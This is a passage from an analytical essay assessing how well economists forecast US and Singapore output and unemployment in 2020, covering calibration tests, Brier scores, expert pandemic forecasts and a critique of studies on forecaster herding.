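| 13 May | Some states reopening | −32% | −6.6% |

The Wall Street Journal's panel cut its second-quarter forecast by about 34 points between February and May. It had cut 2 points by 10 March, when the March survey closed, and a total of 27 by 8 April. The January and March figures come from EconomicGreenfield's *The January 2020 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey* (2020) and *The March 2020 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey* (2020), and the later ones from the blog's posts on the April and May 2020 surveys.

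The March answers are hard to defend. The economists sent them between 6 and 10 March, as Italy was locking down and after IMF staff had told every country desk to assume disruption within its own country. Three-quarters of the panel expected the virus to cut 2020 growth by more than half a percentage point, but the average forecast for December unemployment was 3.9%, against 3.5% at the end of 2019.

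Their recession odds were much more pessimistic than their point forecasts. On average, they put the chance of a recession within twelve months at 48.8%, up from 25.6% in February. If growth were 1.9% without a recession and −2% with one, which would be mild by historical standards, expected growth would be 0.512 × 1.9 − 0.488 × 2, or about zero. Their average forecast was 1.2%. Some of the recessions they had in mind would have started too late to affect 2020 much, but many economists still seem to have reported the outcome they thought most likely, without accounting for the chance of a recession.

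Forecasts in other polls taken at about the same time were no lower. *Macro Forecasting Uncertainty* (Christopher 2020), a presentation by the chief economist of New York State's budget office, reproduces the March results from Blue Chip, a long-running monthly survey of business economists. The Blue Chip consensus for second-quarter growth was 1.0%, and the ten lowest forecasts averaged −0.1%. The Bloomberg consensus was still 1.8% on 12 March, nearly two points above the Journal's average that week. Since the Journal collected new answers every month, the gap supports the suspicion that old forecasts were keeping the Bloomberg figure high.

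California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March. The Journal's next survey came out almost three weeks later, with a second-quarter forecast of −25% and a 96% chance of a recession. Some of the delay was therefore due to the survey schedule, as it was at the IMF. The gap was longer at the Philadelphia Fed, which ran no survey between February and May. Its published median for the second quarter went from 2.1% straight to −32.2%, and in April its latest forecast was still one made before the pandemic hit America in force.

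### Right about the quarter, wrong about the year

By mid-May the panels' forecasts for the second quarter were close to one another. The table adds a fourth group, the private forecasts in *Forecasters see steep drop in GDP in 2020* (Evans, 2020), which Evans collected for a speech as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. All figures are annualised.

| Forecasts made in May 2020 | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
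|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Fed panel, median | −32.2% | 10.6% | 6.5% |
| Journal panel, average | −32% | 9% | 6.9% |
| FiveThirtyEight/IGM academics, median | −34% | | |
| Private forecasters in Evans, median | −36.1% | 19.7% | 9.4% |
| First published outcome | −32.9% | 33.1% | 4.0% |

The Philadelphia Fed's figures come from its full release, *Sharply Lower Growth in the Current Quarter, Followed by Recovery* (2020), and The Wall Street Journal's quarterly figures come from its newsletter, *The Recovery May Come More Slowly Than We Would Like* (2020).

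Against BEA's first estimate for the second quarter, the Philadelphia error was −0.7 points, the Journal's −0.9 and the academics' +1.1. These errors are small for an annualised rate, but they are larger against the later revised figure of −28.0%. Individual forecasts varied widely around the averages. Among the 28 academics who answered, the 10th percentile was −48% and the 90th was −10%.

Forecasters had a lot of information by the time the Philadelphia Fed stopped taking answers on 12 May, when the quarter was almost half over. April, the quarter's worst month, had ended, and the April jobs report had come out on 8 May. Forecasters knew which states had closed which businesses and roughly when each would reopen. To forecast the quarter accurately, they had to add up damage that had mostly already happened and guess at about seven more weeks.

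The forecast for the year depended on the second half, about which the economists knew very little. The next table shows the Philadelphia medians as levels of output beside the current official figures, with the last quarter of 2019 as 100.

| Level of output, 2020 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia panel, May | 98.8 | 89.6 | 91.9 | 93.4 |
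| Current official figure | 98.7 | 90.9 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| Difference | −0.1 | +1.3 | +6.1 | +5.7 |

The differences add up to 13.0 points, of which 11.8 come from the last two quarters. Divided by four, the total is a little over 3 points, roughly the panel's error for the year (+3.5 against the current estimate of −2.1%, or +2.1 against the first published figure of −3.5%). The economists were right about the depth of the downturn but underestimated how quickly the economy would recover.

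In May, the private forecasters in Evans's slide were only slightly more optimistic than the Philadelphia panel about the level of GDP in the third quarter. They expected third-quarter growth of 19.7%, almost twice the Philadelphia median, but after a deeper fall in the second quarter. Their medians imply a third-quarter level of about 92.4, compared with the Philadelphia panel's 91.9. Even the highest forecast of third-quarter growth Evans showed, 25%, was 8 points too low.

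A strong third quarter was likely because GDP for a quarter is in effect an average over its three months. Suppose monthly output was 88 in April, 90 in May and 94 in June, which averages 90.7. If output then stayed at 94 all summer, third-quarter growth would be 3.7%, or about 16% annualised. Wright told FiveThirtyEight in May that the economy "almost has to grow" from so low a base, barring another wave and a return to lockdown (quoted in Hot Air's *Survey of economists*, 2020).

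Many panellists thought that exception quite likely. The academics put only a 54% chance on growth returning in the third quarter, with 23% on the fourth and 22% on some later quarter. The Philadelphia panel's average probability of a fall in the third quarter was 43.8%, so two groups with almost no members in common gave almost the same answer. Individual forecasts varied much more. Of the 35 Philadelphia forecasters who answered that question, four put the chance of a fall at 10% or less and two put it above 90%.

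The academics were not mainly worried about official restrictions. When asked to suppose that most states had largely lifted their stay-at-home orders by 30 May, they raised the probability of growth returning in the third quarter only to 56%. Either they already expected the orders to end, or they thought people would stay at home anyway.

The Philadelphia panel did worse on unemployment than on output, even for the quarter in progress. Its median forecast for the second quarter was 16.1%, and the actual rate was 13.0%. April's rate of 14.7% had already been published, so the forecast implied an average of about 16.8% for May and June. The rate instead fell to 13.3% in May and kept falling. The academics' median forecast for May was 20%, and nine in ten of them forecast 15% or more. The economists Bloomberg polled before the monthly jobs report also forecast too high a rate.

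### Slow to believe the recovery

The Philadelphia panel's forecasts moved closer to the outcome in later rounds. Philadelphia Fed's *Higher Growth in the Current Quarter* (2020), the August release, raised the third-quarter forecast from 10.6% to 19.1% but the forecast for the year only from −5.6% to −5.2%. The median forecast for third-quarter unemployment was 10.0%. July's rate, already published, was 10.2%, so the forecasters expected August and September to average 9.9%, hardly any further improvement. The actual rates were 8.4% and 7.9%. By the November round, in Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), the forecast for the year was −3.5%, the same as the first published figure. BEA had by then published three of the year's four quarters, so this forecast took little skill.

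| Philadelphia median | February | May | August | November | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2020 | 2.0% | −5.6% | −5.2% | −3.5% | −3.5% (first), −2.1% (current) |
| Unemployment, fourth quarter | 3.6% | 11.0% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 6.8% |

The growth forecasts overshot and then rose twice, much as the IMF's did.

Mitchell and Pearce (2023), in *The Wall Street Journal panel of economists*, tracked how the errors in the Journal panel's GDP forecasts changed through 2020 as the economists responded to new data. They found that the panel first underestimated the contraction and then underestimated the recovery until after it had happened. In March the panel's average forecast for the second quarter was −0.1%, but growth was first estimated at −32.9%. Its average forecast for the third quarter was 1.2% in March, 9% in May and 28.5% in October, according to *How Did Forecasters Get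 the Pandemic Economy So Wrong?*, a commentary from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank. The October forecast, made after the quarter had ended, was still almost 5 points too low.

Mitchell and Pearce suggest that forecasters underestimated the third quarter partly because the fiscal stimulus and the limits on people's movement were both of unprecedented size. Forecasters must already have known about the stimulus, because Congress had passed the largest package, worth $2.2 trillion, in March, before the April and May surveys. The academics' answers also count against the idea that forecasters expected too little government money. In May their median forecast for the federal deficit was 19% of GDP for the year to September, and the actual figure was about 15%. Part of that 19% reflects the deep recession they expected, since a deficit also grows when tax receipts fall. Still,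 if they misjudged the stimulus, they more likely misjudged how much it would raise spending.

Business economists were also pessimistic. Axios' *Most economists don't think U.S. GDP will recover from pandemic until 2022* (2020) reported that August on a National Association for Business Economics survey of 235 members. More than 60% expected American GDP to stay below its 2019 level until at least 2022, and one member expected it to recover within the year.

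### Testing the density forecasts

In February the Philadelphia panel's averaged probability forecast gave about a 3% chance that output would fall in 2020, almost all of it for a fall of 1% or less. A fall of 2.1% to 3.0% got 0.03%. A fall of more than 3.0% got 0.00%, so practically nobody gave it any probability.

How badly that forecast did depends on the version of the data. The panel had given no probability to the range containing the first published figure of −3.5%, and 3 chances in 10,000 to the range containing the current figure of −2.1%. Neither is a good result, but under any scoring rule based on the probability of the outcome, no amount of accuracy elsewhere makes up for a zero.

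In February, a single band covered everything below −3.0%, so the survey did not distinguish among deep recessions. In May the bank changed the bands, and the lowest became "less than −12.0%". The new bands may have influenced the answers a little, because respondents tend to treat the options on a form as a guide to what is reasonable.

The May and August densities did much better. One test is the share of the panel's probability that lay below the outcome. For a well-calibrated forecaster, that share should be under 10% about a tenth of the time and over 90% another tenth. The shares in the table are estimates that assume probability is spread evenly within each band. The table also includes the panel's forecasts for 2021.

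| Outcome | Share of probability below it, May | Share below it, August |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth 2020, first figure (−3.5%) | 79% | 75% |
| GDP growth 2020, current figure (−2.1%) | 89% | 87% |
| Average unemployment 2020 (8.1%) | 14% | 22% |
| GDP growth 2021, first figure (5.7%) | 84% | 86% |
| Average unemployment 2021 (5.3%) | 8% | 5% |

The actual figures for 2020 and for growth in 2021 all lie inside the middle 80% of the panel's distribution. Actual unemployment in 2021 falls outside it, and by more in August than in May, although the August panel had three more months of data. Between May and August, the median forecast for 2021 unemployment barely moved, from 8.1% to 8.0%, but the panel shifted probability away from the low rates that turned out to be right.

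All five outcomes in the table were better than the panel's median forecast. They reflect a single surprise, because a faster recovery raises growth and lowers unemployment in the same year and carries over into the next. The 1-in-32 chance of five independent outcomes all beating the median therefore doesn't apply.

The same release gives the probability that output would fall in each coming quarter. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such probabilities as the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Philadelphia panel's average score over the five quarters each round covered was 0.33 in February, 0.07 in May and 0.03 in August. The February score was worse than always answering 50% because output fell in two of the five quarters, to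 which the panel had given probabilities of 12.5% and 14.9%. The August score was good because output grew in all five quarters, as it usually does in the United States.

### When output would recover

The academics' survey asked when GDP would regain its level of the last quarter of 2019, and respondents assigned probabilities to different half-years. In May they expected a long wait. Menzie Chinn, a University of Wisconsin economist on the panel, summed up their view in Econbrowser's *No V Recovery* (2020): "A 'V' it is not". In October they still put the probability of 2022 or later at about two in three, essentially the same as in May, according to Forbes' *Economists Still Don't Expect Things To Get Back To Normal*.

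Output passed its late-2019 level in the first half of 2021. The October forecast that this would take until 2022 or later has a Brier score of 0.67², or about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss. The forecast looks worse still because it had not changed since May, even though unemployment had fallen from over 13% to under 8% and the Journal's panel had tripled its forecast for third-quarter growth.

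Timmermann's explanation was that the course of the virus was still uncertain, which mattered especially for hotels, restaurants and travel. This is somewhat persuasive, because the panel's last round closed in mid-October, before BEA published the third-quarter figure on 29 October and before the first successful results from large vaccine trials. Business economists became more optimistic after those two events. In CBS News' *Business economists predict full U.S. recovery before 2022* (2020), 73% expected output to return to its pre-pandemic level by late 2021, up from 38% a couple of months earlier. The medians in the Philadelphia panel's November round, chained forward from the third quarter, also put output back at that level around the end of 2021.

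The academics had given a recovery before 2022 about a one-in-three chance, so nobody can tell from this question alone whether the panel was badly calibrated or unlucky.

### Unemployment at the end of the year

The academics gave ranges as well as medians for unemployment. Paine and Thomson-DeVeaux (2020), in *Economists’ Best- And Worst-Case Scenarios For The Recovery Haven’t Changed Very Much*, report them for the rounds of 10 August and 8 September, with separate forecasts by race. Their "best case" is the 10th percentile and their "worst case" the 90th, so the two span an 80% range. December's unemployment rates by race come from the Los Angeles Times' *2020 ends with unexpected job losses* (2021).

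| Forecast date | Unemployment rate | Best case | Median | Worst case | Outcome | Within the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | September 2020 | 8.4% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 7.9% | No |
| 10 August | December 2020 | 7.7% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 6.7% | No |
| 8 September | September 2020 | 7.1% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 7.9% | Yes |
| 8 September | December 2020 | 6.2% | 7.6% | 9.6% | 6.7% | Yes |
| 8 September | December, white workers | 5.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | Yes |
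| 8 September | December, Hispanic workers | 7.8% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 9.3% | Yes |
| 8 September | December, Black workers | 10.1% | 11.9% | 14.0% | 9.9% | No |

The panel's median forecast of the unemployment rate was exactly right for Hispanic workers, 0.4 points too high for white workers and 2.0 points too high for Black workers. The panel had put at least a 90% chance on a double-digit rate for Black workers at the end of the year. The rate was 9.9%, short of double digits by less than the sampling error in a monthly household survey. The error in the median matters more. The gap between Black and white unemployment was 5.7 points in August, and the panel expected it to be 5.5 in December, but it narrowed to 3.9.

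The academics were overconfident on 10 August. Unemployment turned out lower than the best case in both of their ranges. A month later their median forecast for December was 2 points lower, because the August jobs report had shown unemployment at 8.4%. Their September ranges were narrower but contained the actual rates.

Four of the seven outcomes fell inside the forecast ranges, which should have held between five and six on average. If the outcomes were independent, a perfectly calibrated panel would score four or fewer about 15% of the time. The true chance is higher because the outcomes were not independent: all seven come from one labour market over four months, and all three misses were on the low side. The table is consistent with either slight overconfidence or none.

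The academics' median forecast for December was 12% in May, 9.6% on 10 August, 7.6% on 8 September and 7.4% in October. The October figure comes from the Structured Finance Association (2020), a trade group. Every revision was downwards, and the last forecast was still too high. The Philadelphia panel's fourth-quarter medians also fell at every round from May. Under Nordhaus's test, an efficient forecaster's revisions should not keep going in the same direction, so both panels fail. The panels had almost no members in common, but they were watching the same jobs reports, so the two failures are little more evidence than one.

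The academics' most accurate forecasts were for fourth-quarter growth, about which they were least certain. In September their median forecast was 6.3% annualised, with 12.7 percentage points between the best and worst cases, and in October the median was 4.9%. BEA's first estimate was 4.0%. Paine and Thomson-DeVeaux took the wide range as a sign of how uncertain the economists still were. That uncertainty seems to have been about right, or a little too great.

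### How the epidemic's own experts did

Economists in 2020 often said that everything depended on the virus, but the people who studied the virus also had trouble forecasting it. In Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter's *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public answered four questions in April 2020 about the state of the epidemic at the end of the year. The experts were statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians, epidemiologists and one virologist, all recruited through social media. Respondents gave a best guess for each question and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

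| Question, as of 31 December 2020 | Experts' median | Outcome | Experts whose range held it | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

If the experts had been well calibrated, their ranges would have contained three of the four outcomes on average. They contained only 1.8, so the ranges were far too narrow. The public did much worse than the experts on every question, and so did the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test. Only the death count was observed directly. The researchers derived the number of infections from the deaths and an estimated fatality rate, so an error in that rate would affect several rows of the table.

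Four of the five outcomes fell within the middle 80% of the Philadelphia panel's May densities. This makes its economists look better calibrated, but the comparison favours them because it sets an average against individuals. Suppose one forecaster is nearly sure that output will fall by between 3% and 5%, and another that it will fall by between 7% and 9%. At least one of them is wrong, but the average of their two distributions runs from −3% to −9%, which hides how confident each of them was. Disagreement widens the average, and economists disagreed a great deal in May 2020.

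A fair test would score each economist's own distribution, as Recchia and colleagues scored each expert's range. This is possible because the Philadelphia Fed publishes anonymized individual answers.

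## Herding among forecasters in Singapore and elsewhere

In May 2020, two largely separate panels of American economists gave nearly the same odds of growth in the third quarter. The panels may have reached the same view from the same data, or some economists may have kept their forecasts close to their colleagues' because standing alone was risky. Economists have several tests for whether forecasters copy one another, and one study ran such tests on the pandemic forecasts of Singapore's economists, whom the central bank surveys every quarter.

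### Why forecasters join the crowd or leave it

Clients cannot see a forecaster's skill, so they judge it from the forecaster's record. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations can do best by copying other managers and ignoring their own information, although society then loses that information. Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides, *Reputational Herding* (2011), describe the mechanism as sharing the blame. In the model, able people all see part of the same truth and the rest see unrelated noise, so agreement is a sign of ability.

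Suppose a client thinks each of two forecasters has a 50% chance of being able. Able forecasters all receive the same signal about whether a recession is coming, and it is right 70% of the time. The others guess and are right half the time. If both forecasters turn out to be right, the chance that the first is able rises to 64%. If both are wrong, it still rises, to 53%. It falls to 47% if only the first is right, and to 20% if only the first is wrong. In this example, agreeing with a colleague helps a forecaster's reputation whether or not the forecast is right, so a forecaster whose own evidence contradicts a colleague's has a reason to hide it.

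Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the incentive to imitate in this model does not depend on able people seeing the same truth, except in degenerate cases.

Publicity gives forecasters a reason to move away from the consensus. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who have regular clients, who track accuracy over time, and occasional clients, who go to whoever did best last time. Suppose ten forecasters all know that growth will be −6% with a probability of 50%, −4% with 30% and −8% with 20%, and that those who get it right split a prize. If all ten forecast −6%, each can expect 5% of the prize, but one who moves to −4% would have a 30% chance of winning all of it. Nobody gains by moving once five forecast −6%, three forecast −4% and two forecast −8%, because each can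 then expect a tenth of the prize. As a result, ten economists with identical beliefs publish forecasts up to 4 points apart.

Survey design can also affect herding. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, point out that a survey may ask for forecasts more often than its members produce new ones, which makes the last consensus a safe number to submit. They add that publishing forecasters' names probably strengthens both the wish to stand out and the wish to blend in.

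Forecasters can make similar predictions without copying each other. The IMF's country desks changed their forecasts together in 2020 because headquarters sent them common assumptions, and the American economists who agreed that payrolls would fall in May had seen the same data on unemployment claims. Imitation is hard to identify because researchers can't see what forecast each forecaster's own evidence supports, only the one published.

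### The Singapore survey

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, has surveyed forecasters since the end of 1999. Each round has 20 to 30 respondents, nearly all economists at banks, investment houses and consultancies. They give point forecasts of growth and inflation for the current and following year, and assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes. The bank keeps their identities confidential, which should weaken the reputational motive to herd, though many probably submit the same forecasts they have already given to clients.

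Chow and Choy (2022), in *Economic forecasting in a pandemic*, studied this survey from 2000 to 2021. They compared the pandemic (2020 and 2021) with the global financial crisis (the third quarter of 2008 to the end of 2009) and with all other years, which they called normal. Their benchmark was a simple statistical model that forecasts growth or inflation from its own values in the previous two years. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points, with the benchmark's in brackets. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so a few large errors count heavily.

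| | Normal times | Financial crisis | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, current year | 3.26 (4.24) | 5.03 (5.22) | 3.44 (7.46) |
| Growth, next year | 3.60 (4.35) | 11.10 (6.93) | 5.28 (7.88) |
| Inflation, current year | 1.01 (1.62) | 0.90 (4.88) | 1.28 (1.49) |
| Inflation, next year | 1.80 (2.14) | 1.62 (1.74) | 1.19 (1.45) |

The economists beat the benchmark in every case except forecasting the next year's growth during the financial crisis. In the pandemic, their error for current-year growth was less than half the benchmark's. But the benchmark was easy to beat then, because it uses only past annual growth, while the economists had weeks of news about the virus by the first survey of 2020.

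Chow and Choy conclude that growth forecasts failed in the pandemic, meaning that errors were larger than usual. The evidence for current-year forecasts is thin, since their error of 3.44 was only 6% above normal. The next-year error was almost 50% larger than normal. These averages cover very few years, and they are calculated from revised GDP because Singapore does not publish old data vintages.

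They also tested for bias, meaning an average error different from zero. In the pandemic the average error for growth was +0.80 points, but with only 66 forecasts the standard error was 0.50, so they could not reject zero and called the forecasts unbiased. In normal times the average error was only +0.26 points, but 797 forecasts made the estimate precise enough for them to find bias. The pandemic forecasts may still have been more biased.

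### Did the economists follow the government?

Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry publishes its own growth forecast as a range. In 2020 the survey panel's forecast was never outside it.

| Survey published, 2020 | Panel's forecast for 2020 | Official range at the time | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.6% | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.5% |
| June | −5.8% | −7.0% to −4.0% | −5.5% |
| September | −6.0% | −7.0% to −5.0% | −6.0% |
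| December | −6.0% | −6.5% to −6.0% | −6.25% |

The panel's figures come from Reuters' *Economists slash Singapore 2020 growth forecast to 0.6%* (2020), Inquirer's *Singapore economy may shrink 5.8% this year* (2020), The Star's *Better year ahead for Singapore economy* (2020) and The Edge Markets (2020). Reuters also gives the March range. The later ranges come from permanent secretary Lim's *Opening remarks by PS Mr Gabriel Lim for Economic Survey of Singapore* (2020), The Financial Express' *Singapore narrows 2020 GDP growth forecast to -7 to -5pc* (2020) and the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *MTI Forecasts GDP Growth of “-6.5 to -6.0 Per Cent” in 2020* (2020).

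The Ministry of Trade and Industry's official figure for growth in 2020, published in February 2021, was −5.4% (*MTI Maintains 2021 GDP Growth Forecast at "4.0 to 6.0 Per Cent"*, 2021). Growth was 6.0 points below the panel's March forecast and 0.4 to 0.6 points above its later ones. The outcome was also outside the ministry's last forecast range, issued in late November when three quarters of data were available. Both the panel and the ministry had expected a weaker fourth quarter. The panel forecast that fourth-quarter output would be 4.5% lower than a year earlier, and it was 2.4% lower.

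The close match could reflect shared evidence as well as economists following the ministry, because they saw new data and the government's reading of it together. The ministry releases its range alongside new GDP figures, and the central bank sends out its questionnaire after the latest official data appear. The ministry may also have known more than the economists did, for instance about when workplaces would reopen, and an economist who learns from a better-informed forecaster is not hiding their own view.

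Chow and Choy tested for leader-following by counting how often forecasts fell outside the official range. For growth they found 6 of 8 in the financial crisis and 1 of 9 in the pandemic. For inflation, where the central bank publishes the range, they found 0 of 5 both times. They assumed that economists who ignored the government would fall outside the range half the time, and tested each proportion against one half with the statistic

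z = (p − 0.5) / √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the proportion outside the range and n the number of cases. They concluded that the economists followed the government on growth in the pandemic but not in the financial crisis.

Their reported values do not come from that formula, which divides by zero for 0 of 5. A variance of 0.25/n, its value when the true proportion is one half, gives results close to the reported ones, though not identical for growth in the pandemic. The last column gives the exact probability of a result at least this lopsided if each case were a fair coin toss.

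| | Outside the range | Reported z | z from printed formula | z with variance 0.25/n | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, financial crisis | 6 of 8 | 1.41 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 29% |
| Growth, pandemic | 1 of 9 | 2.20 | 3.71 | 2.33 | 3.9% |
| Inflation, each crisis | 0 of 5 | 2.24 | undefined | 2.24 | 6.3% |

The table omits the signs of z because they do not matter here. Chow and Choy mark the last two rows as significant at the 1% level, which requires a z of at least 2.58. By their own figures, both results are significant only at the 5% level, and on the exact calculation the inflation result is not significant even at that level.

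A sample of nine is also odd for a panel of 20 to 30 people. The table's note describes the sample as a count of forecasters, but the numbers are closer to the number of times that official forecast ranges were issued. The ministry usually gives a range for the current year in the first three quarters and for the next year in the last two, which makes eight occasions in the financial crisis. The central bank's inflation ranges make five. For the pandemic, the same calendar gives ten and six, each one more than the study's count. If the study did count occasions, they were not independent, because several were forecasts of the same year made a few months apart.

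The most serious weakness is the assumption that independent forecasts would fall outside the official range half the time. The figure of one half comes from the test that Rülke and colleagues used, where it is justified because an honest forecast should be above the eventual outcome about as often as below it. The chance of falling outside an official range, however, depends on the range's width. If economists ignored the government and their forecasts happened to centre on the middle of its range with a standard deviation of one point, about 13% would fall outside a range as wide as the one in May 2020 (3 points), and about 80% outside one as narrow as November's (half a point). A result of 1 in 9 would therefore be unremarkable with wide ranges.

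The study also misstates the ranges. A footnote lists the official forecasts for 2020 as 4–7%, 6–7% and 6–7%, all positive, though the ministry came to expect a deep recession that year. With minus signs added, the first would match May's range, but no official range for 2020 was −7% to −6%. If those figures went into the test, the count of 1 in 9 is unreliable too.

### The herding test

Chow and Choy tested for herding by subtracting the consensus from each economist's forecast, pooling the differences within each crisis, and checking whether their average differed from zero. They could not reject an average of zero for growth or inflation in either crisis, and concluded that the economists herded.

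The average difference from the consensus had to be about zero, because differences from a group's own mean always cancel. Forecasts of −9%, −6% and −3% have a consensus of −6% and differ from it by −3, 0 and +3 percentage points, which average zero. Forecasts of −6.1%, −6.0% and −5.9% also give an average difference of zero. This test would therefore give the same result whether economists agreed closely or disagreed widely.

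Chow and Choy then tested each economist's average difference from the consensus separately, which could at least have produced evidence against herding. For growth forecasts, 8 of 25 economists differed significantly from the consensus in the pandemic, compared with 7 of 23 in the financial crisis. For inflation, the counts were 7 of 25 and 6 of 20. They treated the rest, about two-thirds, as herding.

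Failing to show that an economist differs from the consensus doesn't show that they follow it. An economist who is 2 points above the consensus in one survey and 2 below in the next has an average difference of zero, despite never being near the consensus. Small samples also make real differences hard to detect. If an economist is truly half a point more optimistic than the group on average, and their differences vary around that with a standard deviation of one point, a test on eight forecasts would detect the optimism less than a quarter of the time.

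Eight of the 25 economists differed significantly from the group. If none had differed systematically, a test at the 5% level would have flagged one or two by chance. Successive forecasts of the same year are not independent, which probably inflates the count, but eight still suggests that Singapore had some persistent optimists and pessimists.

Chow and Choy did not run either test on normal years, so their results cannot show that the pandemic made economists more inclined to follow others. They attribute the bias towards low inflation forecasts in the crisis to a combination of leader-following and herding. But inflation forecasts were also too low in normal times, by an average of 0.42 points, compared with 0.59 in the pandemic.

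### Uncertainty rose for growth but not for inflation

The study's analysis of the probabilities is more reliable. Averaging a panel's distributions mixes disagreement with uncertainty, as it did for the Philadelphia panel, so Chow and Choy measured the spread of each economist's own distribution. They used half the distance between its 16th and 84th percentiles, which equals the standard deviation for a normal distribution. They averaged these spreads across economists to measure stated uncertainty, and used the standard deviation of the economists' medians to measure disagreement. They also removed the seasonal pattern, since economists grow more certain as the year goes on.

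Forecasters' stated uncertainty about growth had fallen to low levels by 2018 and 2019, then jumped when the pandemic arrived. For the current year it slightly exceeded its level in the financial crisis, and for the next year it reached a record. An index of economic policy uncertainty, based on counts of newspaper articles in 21 of Singapore's trading partners, also jumped at that time.

Economists disagreed less about current-year growth than they had in the financial crisis, even though each was less certain on average. Herding could produce this pattern, but so could independent forecasters reacting to the same alarming news. Disagreement was almost always below stated uncertainty in calm years too, so the gap between them is not evidence of herding specific to crises.

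For inflation, neither measure moved much. The survey's median forecasts in September 2020 were −0.4% for that year and 0.7% for 2021 (Singapore Management University, *Inflation Expectations Decline with a Rise in Global Economic Uncertainty*, 2020). Chow and Choy take the stability of both measures as evidence that expectations were firmly anchored. It could equally reflect overconfidence, because errors in current-year inflation forecasts were about a quarter larger than in normal times while the economists' ranges stayed the same width. Chow and Choy cannot compare this with 2008, since the survey began asking for inflation probabilities only in late 2017.

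### Why herding tests contradict one another

Other researchers have used better tests but still disagree about herding. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, lists twenty earlier studies. Roughly seven reported herding and roughly ten reported anti-herding, in which forecasters exaggerate their differences. He shows that one ordinary kind of behaviour can produce both findings.

Suppose economists forecast growth without paying attention to one another. Everyone's best estimate is −6%, but one economist publishes −5% because of a quirk in a spreadsheet, then −6% in the next survey once the quirk has gone. One common test for herding looks at whether people who were above the consensus later revise downwards, so this economist appears to herd. Another test looks at whether forecasts above the consensus tend to be too high, so the same economist also appears to exaggerate.

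Clements calls such differences noise, meaning anything in a forecast that does not make it more accurate, such as a stubborn belief about long-run growth or a poor model. He ran the tests separately on each of about 150 economists in the Philadelphia Fed's survey from 1981 to 2013. The revision test suggested that around 60% of them herded when forecasting inflation, while the error test suggested that about half exaggerated. A third test, which noise does not affect, rejected independence for relatively few. Noise would produce this pattern, but it also fits economists who see the state of the economy only through imperfect signals of their own.

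Honest forecasters will also appear to herd if a researcher assumes that they knew the current consensus when they could only have known the previous one. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt used currency forecasts from 1995 to 2024 and found signs of herding in 86% of cases when their revision test used the current consensus, but in 44% when it used the previous one. On balance, their tests pointed towards exaggeration.

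The claim that forecasters herd more in crises comes mainly from Rülke and colleagues, who studied 226,851 growth forecasts for 45 countries up to 2011. Their test uses forecast errors, because forecasts shaded towards the consensus are too low when they are above it and too high when they are below it. The test statistic is 0.5 for honest forecasts, lower for herding and higher for exaggeration. For current-year forecasts, it showed exaggeration in 20 countries and herding in 9, including Argentina, Mexico and Turkey.

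Comparing countries and years, they found an average of about 0.57 in calm times. It fell by about 0.07 for each point on a crisis index from 0 to 6, which adds a point for each event such as a banking crisis, a currency crash or a default. At two points, it would be about 0.43, which indicates herding. The pandemic, however, brought very deep recessions, often without a banking collapse or default, and recessions had no statistically significant effect on herding in this study.

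Slow revision could also explain part of the result. Suppose last month's consensus was −2%, an economist's evidence now points to −6%, and caution leads them to publish −4%. The forecast is below the consensus and still too high, so this test counts it as herding even if the economist never looked at the consensus. Forecasters have long been slow to revise in recessions. Allayioti and Garratt, whose data include 2020, found that a wide range of uncertainty measures did little to explain herding or its opposite among currency forecasters.

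### Stock analysts and Polish economists

Comparing people who faced the same news but different local conditions avoids some of these problems. *Panic herding* (2024), in the *Journal of Economics and Business*, uses differences in the timing and severity of local COVID-19 outbreaks to study stock analysts' forecasts after companies reported earnings. Analysts with more exposure to the virus stayed closer to the consensus but were no more pessimistic. The paper's explanation is that the experience made them more risk-averse. Common information is a poor explanation, since an outbreak near an analyst's home reveals little about the profits of a company elsewhere. But analysts with sick relatives or closed offices may also have had less time for their own analysis, which would keep them near the consensus even if their attitude to risk had not changed.

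Polish forecasters disagreed more than usual in 2020. Rybacki and Gniazdowski (2021), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in Poland*, measured disagreement by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of forecasts entered in two newspaper contests, mostly by bank economists. In June 2020 the gap for company employment was 16 times its usual size, though only 0.6 of a percentage point, and in December it was still about five times its usual size. Disagreement about industrial production had largely subsided by autumn. For retail sales, where economists could track card payments, it had fallen a long way by December but was still twice its normal level.

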